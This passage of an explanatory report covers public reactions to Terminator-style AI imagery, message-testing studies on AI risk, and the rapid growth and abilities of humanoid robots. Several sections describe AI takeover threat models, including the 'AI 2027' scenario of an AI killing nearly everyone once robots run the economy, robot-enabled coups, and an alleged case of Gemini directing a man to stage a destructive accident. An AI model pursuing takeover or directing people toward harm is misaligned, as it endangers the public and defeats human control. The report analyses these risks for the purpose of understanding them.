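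Obozintsev's 176 university students gave much darker answers, and many wrote things like "robot apocalypse" or named the film. But they had just read an article about AI and answered questions about whether it made them worried or afraid. People in the national survey gave their thoughts without that preparation, so their answers are probably the better guide to what comes to mind unprompted.

### Does the picture itself matter?

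One experiment in the same March 2020 survey did compare robot pictures with other pictures. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) randomly showed people one of three sets of images or no images. The first set showed a Terminator with the Skynet logo and the villain Ultron from the *Avengers* films; the second, two friendly real robots; and the third, an Amazon smart speaker and the Siri logo. Some people also read that AI could solve many of the world's problems, some that it "could spell the end of humanity", some both and some neither.

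The pictures had no significant effect on their own, but they made a small difference in combination with the text. On a scale from 0 to 4, support for AI was lowest (2.22) among people who saw the film villains alongside the warning and highest (2.70) among those who saw the Amazon and Siri images alongside the hopeful message.

Advocates feared that a Terminator would make their warning look ridiculous, but participants in the experiment by Bingaman and colleagues did not dismiss the warning when it came with film villains. This mildly supports skluug's view. However, the researchers asked whether people supported developing, funding or banning AI, not whether they found the warning believable or what they thought the danger was. Someone could become more hostile to AI and still believe that the problem is robots with guns. The experiment also lasted only a few minutes, so it is weak evidence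 of how people are affected by seeing the Terminator skeleton in the newspaper for ten years.

Some evidence suggests that a better explanation can change how people picture AI. FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports message tests in which the two most effective definitions of AI made people more likely to understand that it detects patterns in data, and less likely to focus on it as sentient or conscious. This is close to one of the corrections that the Future of Life Institute wanted to make, but it is incomplete, because a person who learns that AI detects patterns might conclude that it can't be dangerous.

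### From silly to distracting

After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, a different objection became popular. Critics such as the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said that talk of extinction drew attention away from the harm that AI was already doing, such as spreading misinformation or reproducing bias. Critics can make this objection whether the AI is pictured as a robot or as a bodiless superintelligence, so changing the picture doesn't answer it.

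*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. People who read about existential risks became more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently become less worried about present harms, which people in every group considered more likely than a catastrophe.

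The results were a bit less clear-cut than the title suggests. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed significance after correction for the number of tests. The larger third experiment didn't reproduce the drop. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) predicts the opposite, that learning about one danger makes people more alert to others. The first experiment gave some support to that prediction, which also faded in the third.

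The experiments suggest that individual readers can worry about two things at once. But governments and newspapers have limited time and money, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, regulation and the public agenda. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) looks at one part of this question, the critics' claim that talk of existential risk attracts investment to AI companies. It finds no evidence for the claim and considers ChatGPT a simpler explanation for the money. One of the researchers works at the Future of Life Institute, so they are not neutral, but the critics still need to show that the talk caused the investment.

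### Jobs and children

By 2025 some people who wanted action on AI risk had concluded that it didn't matter which apocalypse the public was warned about. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that extinction warnings don't mobilise the public, whether or not they are true. In their view, people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and have nothing in their own lives to compare with an AI takeover. Films provide a comparison, but the team thinks they also make the subject feel like a story about supervillains.

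An October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans tested 18 messages about AI risk, three for each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, behind inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

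This method can only rank messages, so a message can come last and still persuade many people. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% say they are concerned about losing control of AI. The problem seems to be more that people give the idea low priority than that they reject it. In the team's June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, AI ranked below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. When asked about particular effects of AI, 60% were worried about relationships and 57% about jobs.

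The test didn't include a message about killer robots, so it doesn't show whether advocates were right to drop them in favour of misaligned software. It suggests that both would be less effective than a message about jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public pressure over jobs and children will lead to rules that also reduce the larger risks. They haven't tested whether it would, and a government could pass a strict law on chatbots for children without doing anything about AI takeover.

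## Humanoid robots since 2023 and the return of the question of bodies

Investors were putting billions of dollars into robots while advocates were telling journalists that a dangerous AI needn't be one. Many of these robots are humanoids, with arms, legs and roughly human proportions, so some products now look a bit like the imagery advocates wanted to retire. This again raises the question of embodiment, meaning what changes when an AI system has a physical body with sensors and moving parts.

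### Tens of thousands of humanoids

For decades, engineers built a separate control program for each job, such as climbing stairs or stitching a wound. Since late 2023, companies have spent heavily on robot foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that turn instructions and camera images into robot movements. The Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* (2026) describes one popular way to make them. Developers take a model that has already learned from text and images, reassign the least-used entries in its vocabulary to stand for movements, and train it further on recordings of people steering robots by remote control. A user can then tell the robot to tidy the kitchen without programming each step. By mid-2026, companies making these models, or humanoids to run them, had raised more than $18.7 billion.

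The number of humanoid robots has also grown quickly. The research firm Omdia counted just over 13,000 shipped in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly 300% more than a year earlier. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026), a Taiwanese news report of 4 December, gives Counterpoint's third-quarter count as over 16,000, for a nine-month total of over 38,000. These counts are rough. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports another research firm's count of 19,100 worldwide and a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese makers alone shipped more than 30,000.

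Few of these robots do ordinary physical work. IDC (2026), a market research firm, reported in April that more than 85% of deployments were for performances, education, data collection and guided tours. Counterpoint Research put manufacturing at 13% and warehousing and logistics at 5% in the first half of 2026.

### What the robots can do

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's newest robot model in November 2026. In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid running DeepMind's models sorted car parts with a 96% success rate. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, the robot picked metal brackets out of bins in the order the line needed them and placed them in the right containers. One model kept track of the job while another moved the arms and hands. Google DeepMind did not disclose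 how many attempts the robot made, how long they took or how fast the line was running, so the figure shows that a humanoid can do this job but not that it can replace the person who does it now.

The same month, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested whether general-purpose language models could control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model had five practice episodes for each of ten tasks, then faced ten new scenes per task with only the notes and code it had written during practice. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. The models did much worse at household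 chores. In 90 attempts, they got a total of five dishes into the dishwasher and no laundry into the washing machine.

Real robots are harder to control than simulated ones, but the same model did better than its predecessor there too. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), another Chinese report, describes a test of 16 tasks on real two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, compared with 19.6% for the OpenAI model of two months earlier. Astra also tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, which no AI had previously done in that test.

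These results were a surprise, because earlier in 2026 the Physical AI Safety Institute had written that language models performed poorly when they controlled robots directly. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes it using a cheap robot arm to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge and producing a very good likeness after five rounds. By late November, language models held the top two places in a ranking by the robot-testing company Playground, ahead of every model designed specifically for robots. But Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) also warns that robots are still slow and that most of the tasks it tracks on real robots remain unsolved.

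### The film comparison returns

Stoddard's *Rise of the Machines*, an article for the South African news site Daily Maverick, reported Counterpoint's estimate that 16,000 humanoid robots were installed in 2025. The headline repeats the subtitle of the third *Terminator* film, though the article is about production and sales. It is a bit less misleading than it would be on an article about misaligned software, because the subject is humanoid robots. But one headline doesn't show that comparisons to *Terminator* have become more common.

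Some safety researchers have also gone back to illustrating AI risk with a fictional robot uprising, after advocates spent years explaining that they were not worried about one. Benjamin Alt, Laurie Burns-Mill and Andrew Nelson, who are launching a research group called Convergent Robotics, quote Karel Čapek's 1920 play *Rossum's Universal Robots*, which introduced the word "robot". They describe the play's murderous robots as misaligned and argue that safety research should help us avoid such a future.

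### One software update away

The strongest case that robots create a new kind of danger comes from RAND, an American research organisation. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving an enemy. If many robots share a software flaw, an attacker who finds it might gain control of all of them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, could help find such flaws and then direct many machines at once. In one scenario, robots, vehicles and drones attack the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach together and disrupt a third of America's container shipping capacity. People who could repair the damage might be hard to find if robots had already taken their jobs.

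Vermeer and colleagues reach "millions" by counting driverless vehicles, drones and other mobile robots. The 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months of 2026 would barely change the total.

Their main advice is to leave out any ability that a robot doesn't need for its job, because a hacked Roomba can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. They also suggest limiting robots' speed and strength, and allowing software updates only while a robot is plugged in at an authorised charging station. They raise the possibility of blocking wireless signals except from authorised controllers and keeping AGI out of the systems that control robots. They would ban the sale of armed, AGI-enabled general-purpose robots to civilians. They accept that robots will probably do more good than harm in most settings, and that nearly all of these restrictions would have an economic cost.

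The results from autumn 2026 suggest that a rule keeping the most general AI out of robots could leave people with much worse robots, if general-purpose models turn out to be the best robot controllers. Vermeer and colleagues allow a compromise, in which an AGI designs a narrower controller and the robot runs only that controller.

### No need to persuade anyone

An AI without a body usually needs a person to carry out its physical plans. The Physical AI Safety Institute argues that a capable robot would remove this dependence. It cites a lawsuit alleging that Google's Gemini sent a man to a storage unit at Miami International Airport to stage an accident that would destroy a truck. The man got tired of waiting for the truck and went home.

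But if the allegation is true, the man was willing to go, and the plan failed because there was no truck, which would have stopped a robot too. The organisation also acknowledges that the alleged instructions came out of a long conversation, and that it knows of no evidence that current models pursue such goals without one. It concedes that it would be easier for today's AI systems to get a human to do something than to do it with a robot.

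The example is part of a broader complaint that safety research overlooks physical AI, which acts directly on the world through robots, drones and vehicles. According to the Physical AI Safety Institute, most researchers assume that a dangerous AI will cause harm by hacking computers or instructing people, and that it will be built and trained like today's language models. The first assumption looks weaker as robots improve, but the second has held up better than the organisation expected, since the models that now lead Playground's ranking are language models. Research on making language models safe should therefore be at least partly relevant to robots, although a model trained to refuse a dangerous request in a chat may not detect the same danger when it controls a robot in a kitchen.

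### Recalls and coups

Alt and colleagues add that physical actions are often irreversible. A robot might hand a knife to a toddler, or an automated laboratory might accidentally release a toxic compound. Plenty of digital harm is irreversible too, such as a leak of private data, so the difference is one of degree. Still, this difference makes trial and error a worse way to learn what a physical system will do.

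A faulty robot may also be harder to withdraw than a faulty chatbot. A company can replace a chatbot on its own servers, while shutting down a fleet of robots may require people to visit warehouses, hospitals and homes. A permanent network connection would make a recall faster, but it would also give attackers a way in. RAND's proposals have the same problem, since they would block most wireless signals but require a secure channel for human controllers and a receiver for shutdown orders. Even a successful shutdown can cause harm if the robot is a drone in mid-air or is holding up something heavy.

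Their most political argument is about coups, and it doesn't depend on the humanoids now working in theme parks. A leader who wants to seize power illegally needs soldiers to go along with it, and soldiers can refuse. If robots do most of the soldiers' work, the number of people who must agree could fall from thousands to a few at the top. The danger, as with the drones in "Slaughterbots", is that the robots obey, so they needn't be misaligned. An AI that gained control of such an army would not need even those few people to agree, so automating the military would also make an AI takeover easier.

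### Robots that build robots

Robots play a large part in "AI 2027", a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, but only late in the story. The AIs first become superhuman at research while they exist only as software in data centres. They then design robots and help to run special economic zones where factories can expand without the usual regulations. American factories build about a million cars a month, so "AI 2027" roughly estimates that converting a tenth of the factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. That is more than two and a half times the number of humanoids that Counterpoint Research counted worldwide in the first nine months of 2026.

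In the scenario's darker ending, the AI waits until robots can run the economy and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Drones kill the few survivors. The robots mainly replace human workers, and there is no long war between people and machines.

Other writers call this kind of growth an "industrial explosion", in which robots build factories that build more robots. In their 2025 essay *The Industrial Explosion*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect it to begin with AIs directing human workers, with robots taking over the physical work later. The early stage could therefore involve hardly any humanoids. Alt and colleagues worry that nobody knows how to keep such rapid growth in line with what people need.

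Ordinary market forecasts are much lower. IDC expects shipments to pass 510,000 humanoids a year by 2030, or roughly 43,000 a month. But IDC's forecast assumes normal companies in a normal market, while "AI 2027" assumes that superintelligence runs the factories, so comparing the two does little to test either one.

### Will they learn to use their hands?

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba, thinks humanoid robot companies are taking the wrong approach to dexterity. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he points out that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, which people rely on constantly. Companies have been training robots largely on videos of people doing tasks, which contain no information about touch. Supporters of this approach expect large amounts of data to do for robots what they did for language.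 Brooks replies that engineers already had good ways to record and process speech, images and text before learning systems succeeded with them, but have nothing comparable for touch. He expects that many of the machines we call humanoids will eventually have wheels and simple grippers.

The results for Gemini Robotics 2, which Google DeepMind released in July 2026, give this some support. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that a robot with five-fingered hands succeeded 92% of the time at unscrewing a light bulb, but only 36% at screwing one in and 32% at a task with a dustpan. With simple grippers on other robot arms, success rates ranged from about 74% to 90% on different tasks. The knot and the unfolded T-shirt are evidence on the other side, because both involve soft materials that change shape as the robot handles them. They make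 "won't learn" look too confident, though they don't show that robots can match human hands.

Others think that robotics will follow from intelligence, and that a superintelligent system would solve whatever problems remain. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that turned out to be good at controlling robots, fits this view quite well. If the view is right, software should stay the main concern, because capable robots will come soon after capable software. Alt and colleagues object that robotics isn't a single problem to be solved. They expect a transition in which robots acquire different skills at different times, and think people will have choices to make along the way. They seem right about the choices, but their argument doesn't establish how long the transition will last.

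Brooks's objection also matters more for some dangers than for others. A hijacked lorry can do harm without robotic hands, but an AI would need either excellent hands or very different factories to do without human workers.

### Does the robot have to look human?

Vermeer and colleagues worry about robots that can move around, handle objects and run powerful AI on board, whatever they look like. They treat humanoids as the extreme case of a general-purpose machine. A human shape has practical advantages because people have designed stairs, doors and tools for human bodies. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* describes a task that a robot arm bolted to a bench couldn't do, in which a humanoid walked to a table, picked up a watering can and bent down to put it in a bin on the bottom shelf.

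A human shape, though, gives a robot little advantage in causing damage. Drones are faster and lorries are heavier, and the attack on the ports that RAND describes relies mostly on vehicles and drones. Fixed machines matter as well. Alt and colleagues note that companies have already redesigned warehouses and ports around automated equipment, and fear that people will gradually lose the ability to run such places themselves.

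A humanlike robot's likability might be its most useful trait to a misaligned AI. The Physical AI Safety Institute expects people to trust and depend on expressive robots more than on disembodied AI, which would make it easier for such a robot to get their help. The robots in The Terminator can also pass for human, but they use this mostly to get close enough to people to shoot them.

### Accidents, hijackings and takeovers

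Arguments about physical AI often fail to distinguish between accidents, attacks by people and takeovers by AI. In an accident, nobody intends the harm, and the machine may have misjudged what it saw. Engineers have long experience in stopping robots from hitting people, but much less in making sure that a general-purpose robot recognizes which harmless-looking actions are dangerous. Robots running the same model may also make the same mistake in many places at once.

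In a hijacking, an unauthorised person takes control of the robot. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have found weaknesses in the safeguards of commercially available robots. Better security would help prevent hijackings even if AI never became much more capable. Vermeer and colleagues are mainly concerned with this danger. Although they mention misaligned AGI, their table of possible attackers lists states, organised groups and individuals, but not an AI acting on its own.

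A takeover by AI would require much more: goals that conflict with ours, access to a great many machines, and some way to stop people from switching them off or cutting their power. Compared with the tens of millions of workers in Cotra's guess, about 50,000 new humanoids a year, most of them performing or giving tours, add very little to what an AI could do alone. The Future of Life Institute's point that an AI could do harm through an internet connection doesn't depend on these robots, but each one connected to the internet is one more machine an AI could reach.
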